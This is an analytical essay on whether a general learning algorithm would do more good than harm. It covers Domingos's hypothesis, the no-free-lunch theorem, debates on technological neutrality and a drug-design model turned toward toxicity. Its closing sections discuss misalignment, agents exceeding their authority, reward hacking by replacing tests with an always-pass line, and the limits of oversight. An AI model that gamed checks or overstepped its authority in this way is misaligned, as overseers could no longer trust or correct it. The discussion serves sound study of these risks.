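# Would Discovering a General Learning Algorithm Do More Good or Harm?

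## What a general learning algorithm is, and how its effects could be judged

A general learning algorithm is a single procedure that, given suitable data and computing power, could learn to perform tasks or make predictions in any domain, from reading X-rays to pricing houses. The idea belongs to machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn from examples. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, gave it its best-known name in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*.

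People disagree about whether discovering a general learning algorithm would do more good than harm. Those who are hopeful mainly expect faster progress in science and medicine. Others mainly fear that people would use the algorithm to cause harm, or that AI systems might pursue goals nobody intended. Domingos thinks the outcome depends on how people use it. Nobody has yet shown that they have a fully general learning algorithm, so the evidence about its effects is indirect. It consists of conceptual arguments, formal models, the history of earlier discoveries, experiments with present-day AI, the record of AI already in use, and surveys of opinion.

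### Learning from data

Traditionally, a programmer tells a computer what to do, step by step. A learning algorithm, or learner, works out the steps from examples. A spam filter, for instance, can hold a number, called a weight, for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and turns the total into a score between 0 (wanted) and 1 (spam). The weights start out arbitrary. If a user has marked a message as spam, the correct score is 1. If the filter gives it 0.3, the error is 0.7 and the squared error is 0.49. The algorithm slightly raises the weights of the words in that message, which might bring the score to 0.4 and the squared error to 0.36, and then moves on to the next message. After millions of such corrections, the algorithm has given the word "lottery" a high weight without a programmer specifying it.

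Four things went into this filter. The algorithm is the rule for correcting the weights. The data are the marked messages. Computing power is the chips and electricity that carry out the corrections. The objective function is the measure of success the system is built to increase, which here is how closely its scores match the users' marks. (Engineers often use a "loss" to be reduced instead.) Anyone can change one of the four without changing the others. A similar correction rule produces a medical tool if the data are X-rays and radiologists' diagnoses, or a program that writes spam if the objective function rewards text that gets past the filter. Someone who discovers a general learning algorithm must still find or choose the data, computing power and objective function.

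In reinforcement learning, the data come from the system's own actions, and the objective function is a reward. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) describes a model learning by trial and error to maximise this reward, which the person training it sets.

### Domingos's hypothesis

Domingos conjectures that a single, universal learning algorithm can derive all knowledge, past, present and future, from data. Domingos, in the *Prologue to The Master Algorithm*, divides machine learning into five schools, each with a learner that its followers regard as general:

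- Symbolists treat learning as deduction run backwards, and their learner, inverse deduction, looks for the rules that would explain known facts.
- Connectionists imitate the brain with networks of simple units, and backpropagation traces an error at the network's output back through the connections and adjusts each of them a little.
- Evolutionaries copy natural selection, and genetic programming mutates and recombines whole programs and keeps those that perform best.
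- Bayesians give each rival hypothesis a probability, which Bayesian inference raises or lowers as evidence comes in.
- Analogizers judge new cases by their likeness to old ones, and the support vector machine picks out the old cases that matter most for drawing a line between categories.

Domingos writes that each of these learners can in principle discover knowledge in any domain, but in practice each is good for some things and poor at others. The Master Algorithm would combine the key features of all five. His main example of the benefit is cancer. Every tumour differs and keeps mutating, so the best treatment depends on more facts about genomes and drugs than any doctor can master. He qualifies the whole claim with "if it exists".

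On this account, the field has for decades had learners that are general in principle, but it has yet to discover one that works well in practice on all kinds of problems. How well a learner works is a matter of degree, so people may never all agree that such a learner has been found.

### Whether one learner can work everywhere

The no-free-lunch theorem, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, seems to rule out a general learning algorithm. It shows that, averaged over all the ways the world might be, every learner does only as well on unseen cases as guessing would.

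A small example shows why. Suppose a learner has studied a thousand mushrooms and must now label two new ones, 0 for edible and 1 for poisonous. There are four possible labellings of the pair. Assume that each is equally likely to be correct, whatever the first thousand mushrooms looked like. The table gives the number of correct labels for each guess.

| Guess | Truth 0,0 | Truth 0,1 | Truth 1,0 | Truth 1,1 | Average |
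|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0,1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

On average, the guesses are right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Studying the first thousand mushrooms doesn't improve them, however clever the algorithm is.

This result depends entirely on the strange assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that people often use the theorem to argue that no general-purpose algorithm exists. They then show that, under its premise, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. If the first thousand mushrooms were all edible, a more natural assumption might give the labelling 0,0 a probability of 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each. The guess 0,0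 would then average 1.6 correct labels and the guess 1,1 only 0.4, so learners would again differ in average accuracy.

Lattimore and Hutter make "natural" precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program. A million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten digits shorter than itself. Nearly all conceivable worlds are therefore noise, and so is nearly everything in an average over them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) applies the reply to practice, arguing that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks have built-in biases that suit it.

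So the theorem rules out a learner that succeeds in every conceivable world, but Domingos needs only one that succeeds across the domains of this world. But the reply does not provide such a learner. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so engineers can only approximate a learner that always favours the simplest explanation in this exact sense, and the theory does not establish how good a practical approximation can be.

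Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticized the hypothesis on different grounds in *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (SIAM News, 2015), a review of Domingos's book. He praised the chapters on the five schools but called the arguments for a single algorithm "incoherent", because they use shifting meanings of "data", "single", "universal", "learning" and "algorithm" and so support different conclusions. For instance, Domingos cites the uniform structure of the brain's cortex, which would suggest one mechanism repeated everywhere. Later in the book, he is willing to accept a committee of very different algorithms that combine their votes as a Master Algorithm. Davis replied that a uniform cortex is, if anything, evidence against an algorithm of that kind.

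Domingos also argues from computer science, where a large family of hard puzzles, the NP-complete problems, are in a sense all the same problem, since any of them can be translated into any other. Davis drew the opposite lesson, because there are still probably tens of thousands of different algorithms for particular NP-complete problems, and which one works depends on the details of the problem. A "universal" method could be one that can handle every problem after translation or one that is the best tool for every problem, and only the second would change the world. The word "data" is also ambiguous. Domingos suggests that the results of perhaps a few hundred key experiments would be enough to induce physics. Davis thought the number too low by a factor of at least a hundred. Whatever the number, the results of well-chosen experiments, unlike raw measurements, already contain much of the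 scientist's work.

Davis showed that Domingos had combined arguments for several different claims as if they all supported one. The hypothesis therefore has much less support than the length of Domingos's list suggests, though Davis did not show that the algorithm is impossible. He did agree with Domingos that computers would not develop goals of their own and exterminate people.

### Where the search stands

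In 2015, Davis wrote that machine learning generally meant highly handcrafted algorithms for narrow tasks. But companies now sell general-purpose models that write prose and software and answer questions on most subjects. Zvi Mowshowitz, in the newsletter *AI #195*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 among the new models of November 2026. The Russian news report *Что будет после AGI* (2026), which summarises an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, describes in outline how most current models are made. Developers first train a large neural network on huge collections of data to predict the next element of a sequence, such as the next word of a text. They then refine it to reason and to follow instructions. The prediction stage still matters enough that OpenAI publishes its models' perplexity over time as a gauge of progress, Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*.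 Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; a value of ten means that the model does about as well as if it were always choosing among ten equally likely words.

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from chess, Go and image recognition that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm* treats every large neural network since as a further example. This pattern is evidence for general methods, but it is weaker evidence that a single method will work for everything.

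The recipe comes closer to a general learning algorithm than anything Domingos could point to in 2015, and it relies mainly on the connectionists' backpropagation. But Genewein writes in the essay's Russian summary that the resulting models are still limited in their ability to learn continually, build models of the world around them, make decisions, and form fundamentally new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether extending the present designs will close these gaps or whether a new approach is needed.

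Domingos has meanwhile gone on looking for a unified foundation. Domingos (2026), in *Tensor logic*, proposes a programming language with a single kind of statement, an equation between tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. He starts from the observation that a logical rule and a step of neural-network arithmetic are essentially the same operation. Take the rule that *x* is an aunt of *z* if *x* is a sister of some *y* who is a parent of *z*. Write S for a table that has a 1 wherever *x* is a sister of *y*, and P for a table that has a 1 wherever *y* is a parent of *z*. Then the table of aunts is

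A(x,z) = H( Σ_y S(x,y) · P(y,z) )

where the sum counts the people *y* who link *x* to *z*, and H turns any positive count into 1. Multiplying, summing and passing the result through a simple function is also what a layer of a neural network does, with fractional numbers in place of ones and zeros.

Domingos writes neural networks, logic programs, probabilistic models and similarity-based learners in tensor logic. These cover four of his five schools, but his examples do not include genetic programming. A program reasons by strict deduction when a setting he calls temperature is zero, and more loosely, by analogy, when it is higher. Tensor logic is a language in which people might write a general learner, but the user must still supply the equations and specify the loss. The case for it consists of constructions on paper. The next steps Domingos lists include running it directly on graphics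 chips and trying it in a wide range of applications.

Several new laboratories are trying to build a different kind of learner. David Silver, who led well-known game-playing projects at Google DeepMind, runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, at a valuation of $5 billion, to reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task) by reinforcement learning. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the planned "superlearner" as a system that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience "in a world built to teach it", without predicting human text or imitating people. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, also to build agents that learn continually from experience, but in Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram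 Javed* they argue that the real world is massively more complex than any simulator, so a learner must keep correcting itself against the real world. If they are right, a superlearner trained in an artificial world will still have much to learn when it enters the real one.

Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, is harder to assess. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report from late August, says that the company had published no research and that outsiders knew its direction mainly from Sutskever's interviews. In a November 2025 interview, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and argued that research was due again because current models generalise far worse than people do. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* adds that the chip maker Nvidia has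 invested $5 billion in the company, whose architecture and training method remain undisclosed. It infers that Nvidia must have good reason to believe the work is leading somewhere. That inference is weak because investors at this stage are buying a small chance of a very large return, even at $5 billion.

### An invention that is easy to copy

Someone who wants an algorithm needs only a description of it, while a state that wants a nuclear reactor has to obtain uranium and build the plant. Domingos writes out the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a dozen equations. Such a description can be copied for free, and the original owner still has it.

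The second peculiarity is generality. A vaccine acts on one disease, so its regulators know where to look for its effects. A general learner would be useful wherever there are data and an objective, so its benefits and harms would appear in fields its discoverers never considered. The discovery would also be hard to reverse, because a government cannot take an idea back from everyone who has read it, and other groups could work it out independently. Secrecy of the kind that Safe Superintelligence practises may delay its spread, but nobody knows for how long.

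Data and computing power still limit who can use what they know. Even the laboratories that hope to replace the present recipe want the most powerful chips available. Ineffable Intelligence has arranged to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors through Google Cloud, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, and Safe Superintelligence has secured access to the same platform. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes a rule of thumb from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI: a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On this rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so somebody with a thousandth of a leading company's budget is three such steps behind and can still compete. The essay fairly objects that nobody has shown intelligence to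 lie on a single scale with equal steps, and the rule is at best a summary of trends in test scores.

The resource barrier also falls over time. According to the summary of Genewein's essay, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year, and the efficiency of training algorithms three to six times a year over the past decade. If the trend continues, a task that costs $1 billion in computing today might cost $1,000 in ten years. Even the lower figures multiply to 4.5 times a year, or more than three million times over a decade, so costs could fall a millionfold without either trend speeding up. Both trends would have to last, though, and Genewein points to shortages of good data and physical limits on infrastructure. A limited supply of chips could therefore keep a new algorithm in few hands for some years, but is unlikely to keep any fixed level of ability there permanently.

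### What a verdict has to settle

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, define dual use as the potential of a technology to generate substantial social benefit while also being used in harmful ways. They give the example of a computer simulation of the crowd at a large event. Emergency planners can use it to find a blocked exit, and an attacker can use the same program to find where a bomb would do the most damage. Almost any general capability is dual-use in this sense, whether it has a thousand good uses for each bad one or a thousand bad uses for each good one, so the term does not indicate the proportion of good uses to bad. It also does not cover all harm. Luo and colleagues point out that a simulation built with good intentions can mislead the officials who rely on it because it is wrong.

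Whether the discovery would be good or bad on balance depends on its benefits minus its harms, compared with what would have happened without it. Much of the disagreement comes from that comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm brings a net gain of 10 units a year from 2030, and that a rival laboratory would have found it in 2035 anyway, with the same results. The discovery then adds only five years of gains, or 50 units, however much the algorithm yields over the century. If the effects are bad, the same reasoning limits both the harm attributable to the discovery and the harm a scientist could prevent by keeping it secret. Existing AI systems are also improving, so the comparison has to include the progress they would make without the discovery.

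Judging the effects also requires deciding whose gains and losses count. Luo and colleagues describe a simulation of how immigrants respond to policy, which could help a ministry design better services for them or plan more effective deportations. Officials might count both as successes, but the immigrants would not. Published calculations also differ over whether to count only people now alive or also people who may never exist. The

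 period chosen matters too. If jobs are lost in the first five years and new medicines arrive in the next twenty, someone who counts only the first five could conclude that the algorithm did more harm than good, even if the full twenty-five years would show the opposite.

Finally, anyone judging the discovery has to decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose, in another invented case, that the discovery has a nine-in-ten chance of bringing 100 units of benefit and a one-in-ten chance of doing 500 units of harm. The average is 90 minus 50, a gain of 40, so someone who judges by averages calls the discovery good. They would call it bad if the chance of harm exceeded one in six, so they have good reason to study the odds closely. Someone who judges by the worst case would call the discovery bad whether the chance of harm was one in ten or one in a million.

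## The argument that its value depends on how it is used

Domingos expects the discovery to do more good than harm. He gave his reasons in two interviews six years apart. One was with Simon Worrall (2015), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Revolutionize Our Lives*, for National Geographic. The other was ITIF's *The Hype, the Hope, and the Practical Realities of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 podcast from a technology-policy think tank in Washington. Together they amount to this argument:

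1. Technology gives people power, and a general learning algorithm would give them a great deal of it. (Telephones let people talk at a distance and airplanes let them fly, he told Worrall, and machine learning would be "the ultimate superpower".)
2. People can use this power for good or bad ends, and both sides of a conflict can have it.
3. People restrain the bad uses and build on the good ones, so on balance they use new power for good.
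4. The algorithm will therefore do more good than harm, provided people work to make it so.

Domingos used surveillance as an example of a power that both sides can have. Worrall had asked whether machine learning threatened basic liberties, since Edward Snowden's leaks had shown how much communication the US National Security Agency monitors. Domingos replied that even if the agency captured every message in the world, nearly all of them would be innocent and it would not have the staff to read them, but a learning program could pick out the suspicious ones as people sent them. Suppose people send ten billion messages a day and one reader can get through a thousand. The agency would need ten million readers to check every message, but only ten if a program passed on one message in a million. Domingos called this a potentially very dangerous tool for anyone who wants a surveillance state,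 but added that citizens could use learning algorithms to defeat the people watching them.

So far, the argument shows only that the algorithm could do either more good or more harm. Suppose that people's good uses of computers now do 60 units of good a year and their bad uses do 50 units of harm, for a net gain of 10. A technology that makes everyone ten times as powerful would raise these to 600 and 500, for a net gain of 100. But if the bad uses had done 70 units of harm, it would have turned a net loss of 10 into a net loss of 100. Extra power enlarges the existing gain or loss, so the conclusion that the algorithm would do more good than harm depends on the claim that people restrain the bad uses.

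They also have to restrain enough of them. Suppose good uses bring 100 units, and people attempt 1,000 harmful acts that would each cost one unit. If *r* is the share of attempts that somebody stops, the net effect is

100 − 1,000 × (1 − *r*)

which is positive only if *r* is above 90%. Now suppose the algorithm makes good uses ten times as valuable, but ten times as many people attempt harm and each success does ten times the damage. The net effect becomes

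1,000 − 100,000 × (1 − *r*)

and *r* has to exceed 99%. A society that stops 95% of attempts would go from a gain of 50 to a loss of 4,000 without becoming any more careless. Of course, the people who stop attacks would have the algorithm too, and might stop a larger share. But Domingos needs restraint to keep pace with power, which is a stronger claim than that people restrain bad uses at all.

As evidence, he said in the ITIF interview that people are much better off than they were a hundred or a thousand years ago, and that this is no accident, because they deliberately suppress the bad uses of technology. The record of earlier dual-use discoveries can test that claim, but even a good record doesn't rule out a single loss large enough to cancel the gains. The philosopher David Schmidtz, in *Science, Technology, and Value*, credits technology with adding decades to life expectancy, yet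 writes that people may be standing "on the edge of a cliff", since they could have blown themselves up in 1962.

Domingos does not think the good outcome will happen by itself. He told Worrall that citizens have to understand machine learning, or companies and states will use it for their own benefit. In the ITIF interview, he proposed that society set constraints that AI systems' objective functions must satisfy, and that the government run its own AI systems to police the others. In the interview *The Power of the Algorithms* (2018), he discussed the advance of autocrats and the threats to Western democracies.

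These proposals make his optimism more credible, but he wants the government to do much of the policing. In his surveillance example, the organisation that might misuse the algorithm is part of the government, so somebody would have to restrain the government as well.

### Whether technology is neutral

Domingos's argument resembles value neutrality, the older and more general thesis that a technology is neither good nor bad in itself and only its uses are. He comes close to stating it in Analytics India Magazine's *Interview with Pedro Domingos, the inventor of Markov Logic Network*, where he compares regulating AI to regulating mechanical engineering. He thinks particular applications raise ethical questions and need rules, but the field as a whole does not.

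Someone can accept that technology is value-neutral without being an optimist. In *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, Wayne Iba (2014) defends this view while granting that people have often used technology in negative ways, for which he blames the people.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis in full in his 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs the argument to answer it. Pitt holds that if an object contains values, people must be able to find them by examining it, and he thinks they can't. The plans of a road bridge give heights and depths, but nobody can point to a line on them that is a value. The football stadium at Virginia Tech may mean prestige to the university's president and a step towards a professional career to a player, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would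 contain. Pitt accepts that technology carries values in one sense, since engineers weigh safety against cost and what they build reflects their choice. But he considers this trivial because the same is true of every human decision.

Pitt used a bridge because of a famous essay by the political theorist Langdon Winner, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). The essay describes some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to Winner, the New York planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep twelve-foot buses off his parkways, along with the poor and Black passengers who might have ridden them to the beach. Miller notes that other scholars have disputed this history, so the bridges are weak evidence.

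Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester is more useful here because nobody involved meant any harm. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could justify. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, while production rose. By the late 1970s, mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs.

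Every grower who bought a harvester used it to pick tomatoes, as its designers intended, so none of these losses came from misuse. Domingos acknowledges that machine learning will have losers in the short term. But he divides uses into bad ones to suppress and good ones to build on, which leaves no obvious place for harm that comes from good uses. Such harm does not make the harvester bad on balance. Winner does not add up the gains and losses, and a full count would have to include whatever buyers gained from cheaper tomatoes.

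Winner also thinks that some technologies require a particular arrangement of power. His example is the atom bomb, because any state that owns one, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, needs a rigid chain of command to control it. Supporters of solar panels, by contrast, argue that the panels suit local control, but nobody claims that they require it. He adds that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it, because investment and habit soon make the early choices hard to change. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to weed out the bad consequences later, since changing the design may be very expensive by the time people notice them.

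Miller replies to Pitt that a value can be present in an object without being obvious. Bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from lying down, though most passers-by just see a bench. An investigator can discover this by asking what the bars are for. Under Miller's test, an artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and has those features for no other reasonable purpose. The last condition is hard to meet, since even the bars on a bench might help an elderly person stand up.

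His better reply to the charge of triviality is that objects last. The people who built New York's subway could have made it accessible to disabled passengers. Doing so now would mean digging up much of it, so a decision from long ago still limits where disabled people can go. Software can last too. In 2016, computers from the 1970s that used eight-inch floppy disks still controlled the US nuclear arsenal.

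Much of this dispute makes no difference to the net effect of a discovery. Pitt can agree that a low bridge stops tall buses and still deny that the bridge contains a value, but someone adding up benefits and harms needs to know only how many people the bridge keeps from the beach. More generally, they need to know whether a technology's features affect what people do with it and who gains. Winner's example of the harvester shows that features can have these effects, and Pitt's argument does not show otherwise.

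The historian Melvin Kranzberg took a middle position in his first law of technology: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." In his half of *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (Schatzberg and Vinsel, 2018), Eric Schatzberg complains that Kranzberg's own explanation hardly clarifies the law. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* sensibly reads the law to mean that technology always has an effect, and that other factors, above all good institutions, determine whether the effect is helpful or harmful.

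Kranzberg's example was the pesticide DDT. Rich countries restricted it because it harmed wildlife, while India kept using it against the mosquitoes that carry malaria. People used it to kill insects in both places, but the balance of good and harm differed because local conditions did. So even if Domingos is right that the outcome isn't fixed in advance, it can depend on circumstances that no user chose.

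### How neutral an algorithm is

Edge's *Technologies Have Biases* points out that guns are much more biased towards killing people than pillows are, even though people have killed with pillows. Neutrality can therefore be a matter of degree. By this standard, a general learning algorithm seems more neutral than a gun, because most of a gun's few uses involve injury or the threat of it, while an algorithm that can learn any task has no such bias.

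Miller's test gives the same answer, because learning from data is not in itself a value-laden function, and the features that make an algorithm learn well have an obvious technical justification. Strictly speaking, though, Pitt and Miller are arguing about material objects, and an algorithm is not one. People choose the data, chips and objective function separately from the algorithm, and those choices may not be neutral.

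Domingos said in the ITIF interview that a learning algorithm is just a complicated formula, and that a formula such as *y* = *ax* + *b* cannot be biased about race or gender. This is true while *a* and *b* are unspecified, but learning gives them values that depend on the data and the objective function.

Suppose a hospital has records for 90 patients from one group and 10 from another, and an algorithm must choose between two rules for diagnosing them.

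| Rule | Correct in larger group | Correct in smaller group | Expected errors among 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 |
| B | 90% | 90% | 9 + 1 = 10 |

If the objective is to make as few errors as possible, the algorithm picks rule A, which misdiagnoses four in ten of the smaller group. This can happen without anyone involved being prejudiced. Miller describes a similar case from photography. Early colour film contained dyes that reproduced light skin well, and laboratories calibrated their prints against a picture of a white woman, so darker skin often came out wrong.

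In the hospital's case, changing the objective function could fix the problem, for instance by requiring similar error rates in both groups. Domingos's proposal that society set constraints on objective functions would work well there. The need for data and computing power is harder to address because changing the objective doesn't remove it. A small laboratory that can't afford the chips is in the same position as a small grower who couldn't afford a harvester.

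Domingos saw this problem with personal data. Courtney Hamilton (2016) interviewed him in *Banking on data* about digital models of a person detailed enough to recommend jobs, homes and romantic partners. He thought smartphone makers had an advantage in building them, because most personal data passes through phones, and that Google was in the best position. But he also said these companies' business models were "not ideal", since they want to sell things to the people whose data they hold. He compared giving up one's digital model to switch companies to losing one's memory. He wanted people to control their own data and models, perhaps through companies funded by subscriptions, but he thought things were moving in the opposite direction.

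The same inequality affects his surveillance example. Both sides could use the algorithm, but an intelligence agency might have everyone's messages and several data centres, while a citizen has their own messages and a laptop. The agency would also gain more from the algorithm, because it had too few people to read all those messages, and that shortage had protected citizens. Citizens wouldn't necessarily lose, since encrypting a message takes little computation and breaking the encryption can take an enormous amount.

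In Winner's terms, a general learning algorithm suits large organisations but does not require them, because it is easy to copy and computing keeps getting cheaper. Wide access would also have effects. *On Guns and other Devices* observes that a society in which guns circulate freely differs from one that strictly controls them. This can be true even if each gun is as useful for defence as for murder. Generality makes the algorithm neutral between goals, because people can direct it at almost any of them, but its effect on the balance of power depends on who can afford to run it.

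This argument assumes that people choose the goals. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, points out that technology would cease to be neutral if it had agency of its own. Whether a system built on a general learning algorithm would remain a tool is a separate question.

### One drug-design model and two opposite goals

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed how easily people can turn a beneficial AI system towards a harmful goal. Urbina worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to search for new drugs. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an arms-control conference in Switzerland invited the company to explain how someone might misuse its technology. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health,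 and wrote that they had never thought about misuse before.

Their software generated candidate molecules and scored them. It normally penalised a molecule for predicted toxicity, and the researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead. Within hours, it had produced 40,000 candidates. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

The change was easy because a program that avoids poisons must be able to recognise them. The same predictions can guide a search away from toxic molecules or towards them, and removing those predictions would make the software worse at designing safe drugs. A 2026 review of cancer-drug research, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, describes such methods as working the same way whether they are set to increase or reduce a given property. This case is good evidence for Domingos's claim that people can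 use the same power for good or bad ends. The software had a narrow purpose, and a general learning algorithm would allow the same kind of reversal in many more fields.

The demonstration did not show that anyone could make a chemical weapon. King's College London called the molecules "highly toxic", but their toxicity was only predicted, and the review stresses that nobody synthesised or tested any of them. The people who made the change were also specialists working with their own software. Someone who wanted to cause harm would still need the chemical skill, materials and facilities to make one of the molecules, and would have to avoid being caught. The researchers were worried about this stage too, because many companies make molecules to order and, in their view, face few checks, but the experiment did not test whether this was true.

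This case offers evidence both for and against Domingos's claim about restraint. Experts in the field had worked for decades without considering the danger, and people can't suppress a misuse that nobody has thought of. Once someone asked about it, though, the researchers behaved much as Domingos would expect. They published a warning, withheld operational details, and suggested precautions, including better ethics training, a hotline for reporting suspicious work, and an online interface that would let a developer control how people use a model.

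An interface of this kind works only while the developer controls the model. If a general learning algorithm were public, anyone with suitable data and enough computing power could train their own model without the interface. Preventing misuse would then depend more on controlling dangerous data, large amounts of computing power and the laboratories that make physical substances.

### When the claim can be wrong

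The claim that "it depends on how people use it" is a truism if it means only that people could use the algorithm well or badly. That is true of almost anything, and no evidence could count against it. Domingos's condition that people must work for a good outcome can also become impossible to test. If things went badly, he could always say that people hadn't worked hard enough. To avoid this, he would have to say in advance what counts as enough work, such as passing a particular law or spending a certain amount on defence, and accept that he was wrong if people did it and the harm came anyway.

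The claim is more substantial if it means that people's choices, rather than the technology's features, determine the outcome. One could test this by comparing places with the same technology but different rules. Suppose two similar countries adopt the algorithm and only one limits police surveillance. If wrongful arrests rise only in the country without limits, the rules probably made the difference. If they rise equally in both, these rules are not controlling the harm, and the cause may be something the countries share, such as the algorithm's abilities or its cost. Winner thinks the claim would fail this kind of test for the bomb, because the bomb requires the same chain of command under every government.

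Domingos's claim about restraint is also a prediction that the benefits of machine learning will eventually outgrow the harm from its misuse. He told Worrall to expect winners and losers in the short term and mainly good consequences in the long term. Unless he sets a date for the long term, twenty bad years could not refute the prediction.

A single disaster could prove him wrong sooner if its damage outweighed all the gains, but by then it would be too late to change the decision. Anyone deciding beforehand must rely on indirect evidence, such as how quickly people brought the harms of earlier discoveries under control.

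## Whether people would control what it learns to do

Domingos's argument assumes that the people who run a system decide what it does. If they don't, restraining bad users is not enough, because the system could cause harm even when everyone means well. Researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues ends that its makers and users did not intend. AI agents exceeded their authority in several incidents in 2026, so people's control is already imperfect. The dispute is about whether people would keep enough control over a far more capable learner.

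### Choosing the objective function

Domingos's first reason for optimism is that people choose the objective function. In his 2018 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, he argues that AI systems have no will of their own. A program told to find the shortest route to the airport may try any route, but getting better at the task doesn't change its goal.

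In the ITIF interview, he compared people to DNA. DNA has no understanding of the animals it builds. They are far more intelligent than it is, but he thinks DNA still controls them. If so, people would not have to be as intelligent as an AI system to stay in charge of it.

But people use contraception, even though natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw the opposite lesson from evolution. They argue that a process that selects for success produces a mind with its own preferences, which need not match what the process selected for. For example, people evolved a taste for sweetness when sweet food supplied energy, and now satisfy it with sweeteners that supply almost none.

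Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks this comparison makes control look somewhat harder than it is. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that evolution produced innate drives such as hunger, which then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. Programmers could write the equivalent of those drives directly, which removes one of the steps where the result can drift from what was intended. However, he thinks nobody yet knows which drives to write.

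So people would start from a better position than DNA did, but DNA is a poor example of successful control.

### When an answer is easy to check

Domingos's other reason is that he thinks AI exists to solve problems of the NP-complete kind. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but with the methods known today, the time needed to find one can grow exponentially with the problem's size. Domingos concludes that people could apply unlimited intelligence to finding a solution and would still only have to check that it was what they wanted.

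Suppose a university has to fit 40 exams into 10 time slots so that none of its 1,000 students has two exams at once. There are 10⁴⁰ possible timetables. A computer that tried a billion every second would need more than twenty trillion times the age of the universe to try them all. Cleverer methods often do much better, but checking a finished timetable is easy even without them. If each student takes five exams, each has ten pairs of exams that could clash, so the check takes 10,000 comparisons. The university doesn't need to trust or understand the system that produced the timetable, because the check covers everything the university asked for.

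Suppose a company asks for a drug that lowers blood pressure within twelve weeks. A system designs one that passes the twelve-week check but causes cancer in one patient in a thousand after ten years. No computer can shorten the ten-year wait, and a trial of 500 patients that ran for all ten years would have a 61% chance of including no such case. Someone would also have to think to look for cancer, because the objective doesn't mention it. New policies have the same problem, since the effects of a school reform may take a generation to appear.

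An imperfect check also becomes less reliable as the problem gets harder. Suppose a program generates a million plans at random, of which 100 are good, and a reviewer approves all the good ones and 0.1% of the bad ones. The reviewer then approves about 1,000 bad plans and 100 good ones, so about ten in every eleven approved plans are bad. On a harder problem, with only ten good plans in the million, about 99 in every 100 approved plans would be bad.

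A capable system would not search at random, but that could make things worse if its training rewards approval. Byrnes gives the example of a program that earns points when the code it writes passes a set of tests. It can earn them by writing good code or by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success.

Some researchers hope to use weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones, an approach called amplified oversight. The weaker system might inspect only one decision in a thousand. Byrnes doubts that this would work for long projects. If an AI has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company, a supervisor can't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what led up to it. Inspecting that one decision could take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

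Domingos's argument therefore depends on the assumption that people can write down what they want and check the result before it does any harm. This is plausible for timetables and for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. Serious harm from a product that had passed every check would be evidence against this assumption, and the history of medicine suggests that such cases are not rare even when people design the product.

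### A map has no destination

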